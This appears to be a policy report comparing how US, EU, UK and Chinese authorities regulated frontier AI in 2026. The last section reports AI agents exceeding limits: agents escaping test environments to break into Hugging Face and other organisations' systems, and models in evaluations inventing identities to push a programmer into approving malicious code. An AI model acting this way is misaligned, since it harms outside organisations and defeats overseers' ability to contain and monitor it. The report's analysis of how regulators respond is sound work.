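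The suits probably contributed, but Colorado was already retreating. Polis had signed the original law with reservations, and in August 2025, months before Trump's order, legislators postponed its start to the end of June 2026, so they had until then to keep it, soften it or delay it again. The suits may have made the replacement weaker or sped it up, but it is impossible to tell from the dates by how much.

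The GW Regulatory Studies Center credited the order with cutting back legislation in Utah and Colorado. That is fair for Utah, if the letter counts as part of the same campaign, but only partly right for Colorado. Legislators in both states made the changes under pressure, and by late November 2026 no court had displaced a state AI law on the administration's legal theories. Other states kept legislating after the order. New York finalized its frontier law, Illinois enacted one, and California added two laws on auditors. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, SB 5, although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

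### The FTC's theory of conflict

On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement about conflict preemption. Under the proposal, federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act, which the state had replaced seven weeks before the vote, "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

Trump's order had asked for such a statement. It suggested that if a state makes a company alter truthful answers from its model, the company deceives its users, which section 5 of the FTC Act forbids. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law it enforces, so a judge could find the interpretation persuasive but would not have to follow it. The deception argument also fits the frontier laws poorly, because they make companies publish safety rules and report incidents,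 and a report to a state emergency office seems unlikely to deceive a customer.

### The June draft

Congress returned to the subject on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which proposed replacing state duties with federal ones. It would have required large developers to write and carry out safety plans and report critical incidents. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), it would also have given the federal testing centre CAISI a basis in statute and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

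In return, the draft would have preempted for three years any state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. State rules on how people use AI would have stayed in force, as would laws of general application. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that state laws on companion chatbots would therefore be largely safe but that the three frontier laws might not be. Trahan's office said those laws would be "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

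Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and a former Democratic congressman, objected that the draft would turn the states' floor into "a federal ceiling". His group had already paid for advertisements in Trahan's home state. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that companies would use the freeze in court to attack other state measures. Their worry has some basis because "development" is vague. For example, a rule about how a chatbot treats children may require its developer to train it differently.

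### The FRONTIER Act and Section 9(b)

The revised bill, H.R. 9925, followed on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees. The bill would displace a narrower range of state laws than the draft, but with no end date.

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would forbid states to adopt or enforce any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects:

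- disclosure about catastrophic risks;
- outside audits and verification;
- reporting of safety incidents.

States could still apply general laws, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set terms for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. But the word "new" in the clause makes this less clear, because California's law has been in force since January 2026. A state could argue that its existing duties are not new and that a sponsor's summary does not change the text.

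The FRONTIER Act would replace most of the state rules it overrides with stronger ones. State laws require a developer to report stolen model weights only if someone is hurt, while the Act would count the theft itself as a critical safety incident. A developer would be "large" if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover start-ups that spend heavily before they earn much, which the states' $500 million revenue test misses. The largest spenders would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, whereas an Illinois auditor checks only whether a company kept its own promises.

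Section 8 goes further than any state law. It would let the commerce secretary suspend the training, internal use or release of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and, in an emergency, could come without warning. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. This would be the first American power designed to stop a dangerous model. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way, so the bill would rule out export orders like the one against Fable 5 if they were based on that risk.

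The weakest part of the exchange is its timing, because Section 9 takes effect on enactment but the federal duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later. If the president had signed the July text on 1 March 2027, California would have lost its power to enforce developers' frameworks that day, and no federal duty would have replaced it until 1 March 2028. Illinois's audits, due to begin in January 2028, would have been delayed by only two months. Leveson and Thomas's handbook lists control actions taken in the wrong order as a type of unsafe control, and ending state enforcement before the federal duties begin is a clear example. In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to keep state laws until their federal replacements are ready.

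The clause would also bar states from requiring incident reports for AI models of any size, although federal duties would begin at 10^26 operations. The new Under Secretary for AI Security could raise that threshold but not lower it. If smaller models became dangerous, neither the states nor the federal office could require their developers to report incidents. States also could not require outside approval before a model's release, and New York and Illinois would probably lose their rule that a large developer must file a statement before it operates.

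The July bill also lacks the whistleblower protections that the June draft offered. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the omission. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that employees could send reports through the bill's confidential channel but would have no protection if their employer then fired them. California and Illinois could probably keep their own whistleblower protections, because the three subjects in Section 9 do not mention employees.

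### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a rewritten bill that adopts floor preemption, which would leave stronger state protections in place. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The full text was still unpublished on 29 November.

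Courts would have to decide what "more protective" means. New York's 72-hour deadline is strict, but its definition of an incident mostly requires that somebody has been harmed. If judges compared whole laws, they could not easily say whether New York's was more protective than a federal rule with a wider definition and a longer deadline. If they compared provision by provision, companies would have to follow the stricter version of each, which would keep the strongest protections but also most of the variation that industry wants to remove.

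The midterm elections explain the change of direction. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and will hold the Senate by 56 to 44. H.R. 9925 expires with the old Congress in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that has much less reason to trade away state laws. But a Democratic majority cannot easily enact a federal floor either. Under its present rules the Senate needs 60 votes to end debate, four more than the Democrats have. Trump asked for a single light standard and would probably veto a floor. If every member voted, an override would need the support of 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

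Deadlock favours the states, because their laws stand until Congress acts. Democrats also gained six governorships and full control of six more state governments. The full title of a Senate bill by the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn includes a promise to eliminate "Regulatory Interstate Chaos", but the bill would also give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*.

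Fiefia, Schruers and Butler debated federal preemption of state AI laws in Washington on 1 December. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive, and neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to pass a comprehensive law within a year (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### One standard or many

In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supports the FRONTIER Act, called for uniform safety standards in place of a "fifty-state patchwork". Schruers, who also favors uniform rules, points to laws that require companies to verify a user's age while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. He also fears that states will define AI products differently. He argues that small businesses would suffer most and that some would withdraw from states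 where compliance is difficult.

These are real problems for companies that sell AI products to the public, but they are a weak argument against the frontier laws. Those laws follow one template, and most of their duties do not apply to small businesses. Illinois's audits cost money, but a company would also pay for audits under the FRONTIER Act.

In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. This is a gain to the federal budget, not a saving on companies' compliance costs. About $561 billion of it, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. Federal revenue is roughly 17 percent of US output, so this implies about $3.3 trillion of additional output through 2035. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow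 adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but these covered AI of every kind, so the counts are little help in estimating the cost of the frontier laws.

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can test approaches for Congress to copy. He said the three years of the proposed freeze are "a lifetime in AI". He would still leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep child safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. This division is close to the one in the FRONTIER Act, although his own bill in Utah dealt with catastrophic risks. Butler wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Ordinary conflict preemption could then settle any direct clash.

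The similarity of the frontier laws also weakens the argument for letting states experiment, because Congress can learn little more from three nearly identical laws than from one. The exceptions are New York's supervisory office and Illinois's audits. On 1 December Schruers said that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure, and Fiefia asked how to prevent conflicts of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Illinois's first audits could provide some evidence on both questions in 2028, unless Congress overrides the law first.

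## How often each authority has used its powers

By December 2026, only China's CAC was using its main power routinely. It had approved well over a thousand generative AI services. The European Commission had sent its first formal questions under the AI Act, and the US Commerce Department had stopped one company's newest models for less than three weeks. Britain's AISI had tested the models developers chose to show it.

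### Filings and penalties in China

The CAC publishes its filing totals for generative AI services every two months. The financial news outlet Yicai reported that 988 services had completed filing by 30 June 2026 (第一财经, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026) and that another 124 did so in July and August (第一财经, *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026). The latest bulletin covers September and October (国家网信办, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026).

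| 2026 | New national filings | Total filed | New local registrations | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May and June | 120 | 988 | 68 | 598 |
| July and August | 124 | 1,112 | 133 | 731 |
| September and October | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 |

At the end of 2024 the national total was 302. The recent growth is mostly in local registrations, a lighter procedure for products that run on someone else's filed model. The CAC requires these products to display the model's name and filing number, so an inspector or a rival can spot an app that displays neither. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that the totals are not counts of models or companies.

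Provincial figures are less complete. Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen, had registered 47 services by 20 April 2026, about 9 percent of the national total at the end of that month. In December 2025, Shanghai announced 12 new national filings and Beijing announced 30 new local registrations.

The bulletins report only completed filings, not how many companies applied, how many gave up or how long the others waited. In a steady queue, the average wait is roughly the number of applications waiting divided by the number that leave the queue each month. The CAC completed about 63 filings a month from May to October, so if a hypothetical 300 applications were waiting and few applicants gave up, the average wait would be nearly five months. The steady pace could mean that companies apply at a steady rate or that officials cannot review any faster. Refusals are even harder to count,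 because an office can return a file with objections instead of formally refusing it.

Penalties after launch are also hard to count. The Interim Measures set no fines of their own. They refer officials to older laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, and otherwise allow warnings, orders to fix faults and suspension of the service. In 2024, for example, officials in a district of Chongqing suspended an AI writing website's text generator for 15 days because it had produced banned content.

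The CAC's best-documented sweep began in April 2025 as a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. In June the CAC announced that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, agents and the mini-programs that run inside larger apps. Fewer than a tenth as many services had completed national filing by the end of 2024, so most of the 3,500 were presumably small products that had never applied. The campaign's targets included unfiled services, missing labels, and tools that undress people in photographs or fake their faces, but not help with weapons or loss of human control. Some removals might have involved a dangerous ability, but the published totals would not show this.

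### The Commission's letters of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its powers over models began. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. The 24 August date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers before EU authorities. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late because Borak's report came out three days earlier.

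The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, named OpenAI and Anthropic and said that several Chinese companies had also received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The questions covered three topics:

- safety and security, including how developers use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor a model after its release;
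- transparency, chiefly the public summary of training content;
- copyright.

Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

Accounts differ on which companies received which questions. Anews' *EU tech chief says bloc well equipped to fend off rogue AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes safety questions sent to more than 30 companies, followed by questions on transparency and copyright. According to Mondaq, the safety questions were a separate set, and the 30 or more companies received only those on transparency and copyright. It says these companies had neither published a training summary nor joined the AI Office's informal dialogues. If Mondaq is right, the AI Office used its formal power mainly on companies that had ignored the informal route, as it had said it would.

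The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which may wrongly suggest that a reply was optional. Under the rules for AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. A model developer can also be fined for not answering, according to Mondaq.

By 9 November, 77 days after the AI Office sent the letters, the companies had replied and the office was still analysing their answers. Virkkunen, who had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents, described formal investigations as a possible next step, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had evaluated a model itself, required a change to one or fined a model developer under the Act.

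Sixteen EU member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities under the AI Act, according to a Politico count reported by 72news.ru. More than a year later, six of them (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia) had still chosen none, and the other ten had made only provisional decisions. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to open formal proceedings against the latecomers. The delay affects the supervision of products built on AI models, but not the AI Office's supervision of the models themselves. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and national authorities share enforcement of the ban with the AI Office.

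### The FTC's inquiry and the American states

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report, calls it the first official US regulatory action on AI agents that act outside their instructions. The inquiry also covers METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities and investigates incidents for developers.

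Nobody has published the exact date the FTC's investigation began. On 30 September an unnamed FTC official said the chairman had started it "a few weeks ago", according to ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* puts the start in the summer. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, put it earlier in the year, before OpenAI's agents attacked the developer platform Hugging Face in mid-July. By that account, the FTC took at least three months to issue its first compulsory demands.

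The FTC sent those demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Each contained more than 50 pages of questions about safety incidents, internal safeguards and marketing that might have misled customers, according to Infobae's *El regulador de comercio de Estados Unidos citó a OpenAI y Anthropic* (2026). The FTC also planned to question executives and some of the organisations that the agents had attacked. It had announced no violation when *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) was published. The unnamed official said that the FTC was not telling the companies to stop.

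An earlier inquiry gives some reason for low expectations. In July 2023 the Washington Post reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information about possible harm to consumers, and no public case against the company followed.

The Commerce Department has gone further, but only once, with its June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of the weakness that prompted the order, LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports.

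Among the states, only California had a frontier law in force in 2026, and there is no public sign of a suit under it. States have used older laws instead. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in mid-October, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces users' delusions and helps people plan violence such as mass shootings. Those harms are serious, but few would be large enough to count as a catastrophe under a frontier law.

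### British tests

AISI's December 2025 Frontier AI Trends Report drew on tests of more than 30 models. The institute has since tested others, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview. No EU authority had been able to examine that model by May 2026, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Other British regulators can compel companies, but their AI cases have concerned different harms. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act after people used the Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people. The European Commission opened its own investigation of X under the Digital Services Act the same month.

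### The counts by step

| Authority | Information demanded | Test run | Change ordered | Product stopped | Fine imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: CAC and local offices | with every filing; 1,245 services by 31 October 2026 | possible at every filing; no published total | no published total | more than 3,500 AI products dealt with in 2025, not all necessarily removed | no published total |
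| EU: AI Office, over models | more than 30 companies from 24 August 2026 | none known | none known | none known | none known |
| US: FTC | 2 companies on 14 October 2026 | none known | none in this inquiry | none in this inquiry | none in this inquiry |
| US: Commerce Department | no count of formal demands | by agreement, through CAISI | none known | 1 order covering 2 models, lifted after 18 days | none known |
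| California, under SB 53 | reports that the law requires; no published total | no power | no power | no power | none known |
| New York and Illinois, under their frontier laws | not yet in force | not yet in force | not yet in force | not yet in force | not yet in force |
| UK: AISI | no power | more than 30 models by December 2025, by agreement | no power | no power | no power |

The CAC's figure includes any company with a qualifying public chatbot, however weak its model, while the European figure counts only letters sent to model developers. The ratio of 1,245 to 30 is therefore a poor measure of how closely either authority watches the companies at the frontier.

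The table also omits informal pressure, such as the administration's request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 and the Chinese authorities' meetings with developers.

### What a zero can mean

AISI's counts are zero because Parliament has given it no powers, and those for New York and Illinois are zero because their laws have not taken effect. The zeros for the EU and California are harder to interpret because both authorities could have acted.

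Full compliance is unlikely to explain the EU's enforcement record. The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, and according to Mondaq, more than 30 had not done so. Some may have had only older models, for which the deadline is August 2027, but that is unlikely to be true of all of them.

Lack of capacity better explains the missing evaluations. In 2026, before the European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In September the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Without them, the office can make little use of its right to demand a model's weights.

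Fear of offending American companies probably does not fully explain the Commission's restraint toward AI developers. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. But that law is older, and breaches of it are easier to prove than a developer's failure to properly assess the risk that a model will escape control.

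Quiet compliance is the hardest explanation to check. Mätzler describes the AI Office as very cooperative before August, and developers may have corrected their documents during its informal dialogues. But the office's row in the table would look the same if it had overlooked the problems instead.

California may offer a partial check in 2027, when it must publish its first anonymized summary of incident reports. If the summary describes several serious incidents and the attorney general has sued no one, either the companies followed their own frameworks or he chose not to act. A summary with no incidents would be weak evidence of safety, because in most cases the law requires a report only after someone has been hurt.

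### The Digital Services Act's first year

The Commission's early enforcement of the Digital Services Act gives some idea of how much to expect from a four-month-old power. The Act began to bind the first group of very large platforms in late August 2023. The Commission sent X its first formal request for information on 12 October, about seven weeks later, and opened proceedings against the company on 18 December. By the end of the first year it had opened six proceedings, one each against X and AliExpress and two each against TikTok and Meta, and had imposed no fines.

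The AI Office sent its first requests in about half the time it took under the earlier law, but it has been slower since. The earlier law had produced a formal case within four months, and the Commission had announced none under the AI Act. The difference is small, and the AI Office has the harder job, because a model's dangerous abilities may show up only in tests that take specialists weeks, while anyone with an account can often see a platform's failings.

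The first fine under the Digital Services Act took much longer. It came in December 2025, more than two years after the Act's duties began, when X was fined €120 million. At the same pace, the first fine for a model developer would come in late 2028.

In April 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that paid users to watch videos, and threatened to suspend the reward scheme with interim measures. TikTok suspended the scheme itself two days later, and in August the Commission made TikTok's promise not to bring it back legally binding. A count of fines would miss this case because the Commission didn't impose one. The AI Office could do the same with a chatbot or a model, although its power to impose interim measures on models could be challenged in court.

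## Government responses to the 2026 break-ins by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Because authorities in Brussels, Washington, London and Beijing faced the same events, their responses are easier to compare than their separate records of filings and letters.

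### How the incidents came to light

Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* dates the start of the attack on Hugging Face to 9 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered an attack, and the company worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Around 700 agents took part, ECO reported. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated.

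Hardwareluxx reports that after the OpenAI incident, Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had reached other organisations' live systems. The Anadolu Agency reported that these tests went back to April, so some of the break-ins may have gone unnoticed for about three months.

The reporting deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice start only when a developer learns of an incident, so a company that takes eleven days or even three months to recognise that its own agents were involved can still report on time.

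The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Portuguese journalists in November that other companies had also had incidents, but she did not name them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) also mentions a case in Australia in which OpenAI's agents gained access to a Medicare portal.

### What the European Commission asked

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before going public, according to officials quoted by Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. For OpenAI, "going public" must mean its own announcement, since Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew whose agents were involved. The officials spoke on 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers over models began, and left open whether they would follow up formally.

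| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Officials confirm talks with both companies; the Commission presents 38 additional staff for the AI Office |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers over models begin |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests, to more than 30 companies |
| 9 October | The Scientific Panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| 6 November | The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents |
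| 4 December | Bloomberg News reports that the Commission plans proceedings against both |

*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) linked the new staff to the incidents, which had shaken the industry days before. The Commission probably planned the expansion earlier, because it could hardly have created and filled 38 posts in the ten or so days after OpenAI identified its agents.

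It is less clear when the AI Office first demanded information about the break-ins themselves. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (14 October 2026) reported that the AI Office had sent the two companies formal requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. But Virkkunen describes the August letters as general questions to all the leading developers, and dates the specific questions to 6 November.

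Both accounts can be true if the office included its doubts about the two companies in the general letters. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the August questions on security included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly answer that without discussing the summer's break-ins.

On 9 October the European Commission convened its panel of independent experts to discuss the incidents, monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing and why) and recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable ones). According to Euronews, the experts told Virkkunen that leading laboratories were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported. They also warned that more capable models tend to drift further from their design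 objectives. There is no public sign that the panel then issued a formal alert.

Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* lists the questions of 6 November: how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had corrected their practices. A Commission spokesperson said the office also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

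According to ECO, Virkkunen said she was asking again because the Commission still lacked a complete picture, although the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, she said, and the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. The AI Office was thus relying on the companies' own monitoring, and the press had found cases that this monitoring or the companies' reports had missed.

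The advocacy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain want the EU to reduce this dependence. In an open letter that Uuk describes, they urged EU leaders to follow up the questions with every power in the Act, including evaluations, market removal and fines. They also asked for the capacity to verify what developers claim about their compute and test results. The second request is more useful for these incidents, because a regulator that cannot inspect test logs has to accept a company's own count of its agents' break-ins.

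On 4 December, Bloomberg News reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies as early as that month (Reuters summary in Newpost's *Bloomberg*, 2026). Opening proceedings would let the Commission work towards a decision but would not mean that either company had broken the law.

### Whether the AI Act covers a model in testing

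The European Commission may first have to establish that the AI Act applies. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, and the companies were testing when the agents got out.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He said that the law was never written with agents escaping during tests in mind, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. His reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words, since a developer puts a product into service by supplying it for use, and OpenAI had supplied nothing to Hugging Face. The Act treats real-world tests separately, as Hardwareluxx mentions, but those provisions are a poor fit for an agent that reaches the real world by accident.

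An anonymous Commission official said the office would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The official cited the Hugging Face incident as an example, and Euronews noted that it had affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. Virkkunen has claimed more broadly that the Act covers the whole life cycle of these models, according to Cointelegraph's *La responsabile tecnologica dell'UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi*.

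The Commission's best argument is based on the law's purpose. The Commission lists loss of control among the systemic risks that developers must address, so it would be odd if an actual loss of control fell outside the law because it happened before the launch. The Act's wording gives the Commission weaker support. The official's phrase about affecting the EU market resembles the Act's definition of a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on that market. But that definition concerns which risks a developer has to assess, while Article 2 concerns when the Act applies. A court could accept that a systemic risk materialized in the attack on Hugging Face and still find that the Act did not yet apply to the model.

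Biosafety rules apply to a laboratory before a virus leaks. Under the Commission's reading, the AI Office could act after an agent had escaped but could not order a developer to build a stronger test environment beforehand. The office can still ask about test environments, as it did in August, and a developer that expects to be liable for escapes has a reason to prevent them.

The outcome might instead depend on whether the models were already on the market. The exemption applies before a model's release, and some of them may already have been released. The Next Web identifies one of the two OpenAI models as Sol, the company's flagship, and OpenAI had started a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the end of June. If a released model broke out, the developer would have to argue that it was testing a different version or that further tests of a released model are also exempt. The AI Office has asked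 which models caused the incidents, and the answer could settle whether any had been released.

The Commission interprets the law as covering an escape only if it affects the EU market, and Anthropic's three cases might have had no effect there. The AI Office therefore also needed to know which incidents had occurred in Europe before it could decide whether to act on them.

The Commission can gather evidence despite this dispute because it can fine a company for refusing to answer, as Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin pointed out to The Next Web. Both companies sell models in the EU that the Act clearly covers, which gives the AI Office grounds to ask how they assess and protect those models. The dispute will matter most if the Commission tries to fine a company for the break-in itself. A company that wanted to avoid years in court might then offer binding commitments, which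 would leave the meaning of Article 2 unsettled.

### American inquiries

The United States had jurisdiction over both companies but no law written for such incidents. The FTC's inquiry led to compulsory demands in October. By one account, the inquiry had begun before the attack on Hugging Face, so the break-ins may have widened an existing case.

Consumer law is hard to apply to the incidents because the agents entered organisations' systems rather than consumers'. A deception case looks easier than a consumer injury case, since a company that advertised careful containment would have to explain why its agents got out.

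Virkkunen said in Lisbon that several American states were also investigating, but did not name them. California's frontier law probably did not require either company to report the break-ins, because nobody is known to have been hurt. The state's attorney general could try to apply the law's clause on deceptive models, which does not require an injury. The attorney general would then have to show deception as well as disobedience, and a material increase in catastrophic risk.

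Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the breach of Hugging Face violated an older law, California's computer crime statute. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Hacking laws usually require that someone knowingly entered a system without permission, and it is unclear whose knowledge counts when no employee chose the target.

Federal officials had acted much faster in June, when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same day. No comparable order is known to have followed the July break-ins, although these had real victims. One reason may be that export law gives officials power over foreigners' access to a model, and in July the developers were running the models themselves. Both companies signed the White House Accord in September, but it is voluntary.

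### British and Chinese responses

Britain had technical knowledge of the problem but no powers specific to frontier developers. Between August and November, the ICO monitored events, Narayan proposed a duty to report AI incidents, and Burnham called on developers to report them promptly. None of this obliged OpenAI or Anthropic to do anything at the time.

AISI also saw agents exceed their instructions in its own work. Diário de Notícias, citing Anthropic, reports that the models Opus 4.7 and Mythos overstepped limits in simulations during evaluations in July and August, some run by AISI and some by Anthropic's staff. In one case an agent invented identities to try to persuade a programmer to approve malicious code. The newspaper does not clearly distinguish simulated targets from real ones, so its account is not good evidence of how often this happened or whether any of AISI's tests harmed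 an outsider. Regulators have reason to value tests on simulated targets because they let testers observe the same tendency without a victim.

In September, the Chinese official Wang Lihong warned about sandbox escapes. Officials issued draft export controls on malicious code in October, and in November they announced a plan to require disclosure of incidents. The CAC had no authority over OpenAI or Anthropic, whose tests took place abroad and whose models it had not approved for the Chinese public.

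If a Chinese developer's agent had carried out a similar break-in before the model was offered to the public, the developer would not have had to describe its test environment to the CAC, because it would still have been exempt from filing. Cybersecurity law would apply to the break-in, but someone would first have to trace it to the agent. Several Chinese companies received the European Commission's August letters, so they may have had to explain their containment to the Commission before the Chinese government required them to.

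### Changes nobody ordered

Besides reviewing its old test runs, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model and delayed training its next one by six weeks to strengthen safeguards and alignment, according to Nakanune's *ЕС призвал заключить глобальное соглашение по ИИ* (2026). No authority is known to have required either step. The Commission had asked how the companies' practices had changed, without prescribing a change.

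Anthropic acted voluntarily, but under pressure. By then it was answering questions in Brussels and Washington, had already lost the use of two models once because of a federal order, and had customers to reassure. The public record does not show how much each of these contributed to its decision.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require more than his company does on its own. He has proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days after training for safety checks. Anthropic's own wait is less than 15 days. The usual argument for applying such a rule to every company is that one that waited two months while its competitors did not would lose part of its lead.

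European ministers took up the idea of common rules on 1 December. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, asked the EU to start work on an international agreement, and that his government had earlier proposed placing outside evaluators in laboratories. Evaluators on site might have noticed the April incidents sooner than officials in Brussels reading reports. But the laboratories would have to let them in, and most of those concerned are American.

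### What the incidents can and cannot compare

Counted from Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July, the known formal demands came in this order:

| Demand | Date | Days after 30 July |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, general questions to more than 30 companies | 24 August | 25 |
| US FTC, demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | 14 October | 76 |
| European Commission, specific questions about the incidents | 6 November | 99 |

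The Commission was the first or last to respond depending on which letter is counted, so comparisons of speed call for caution. The dates also leave out informal contact. Both companies had spoken to the Commission before their announcements, and American officials may have been in touch with them just as early without saying so.

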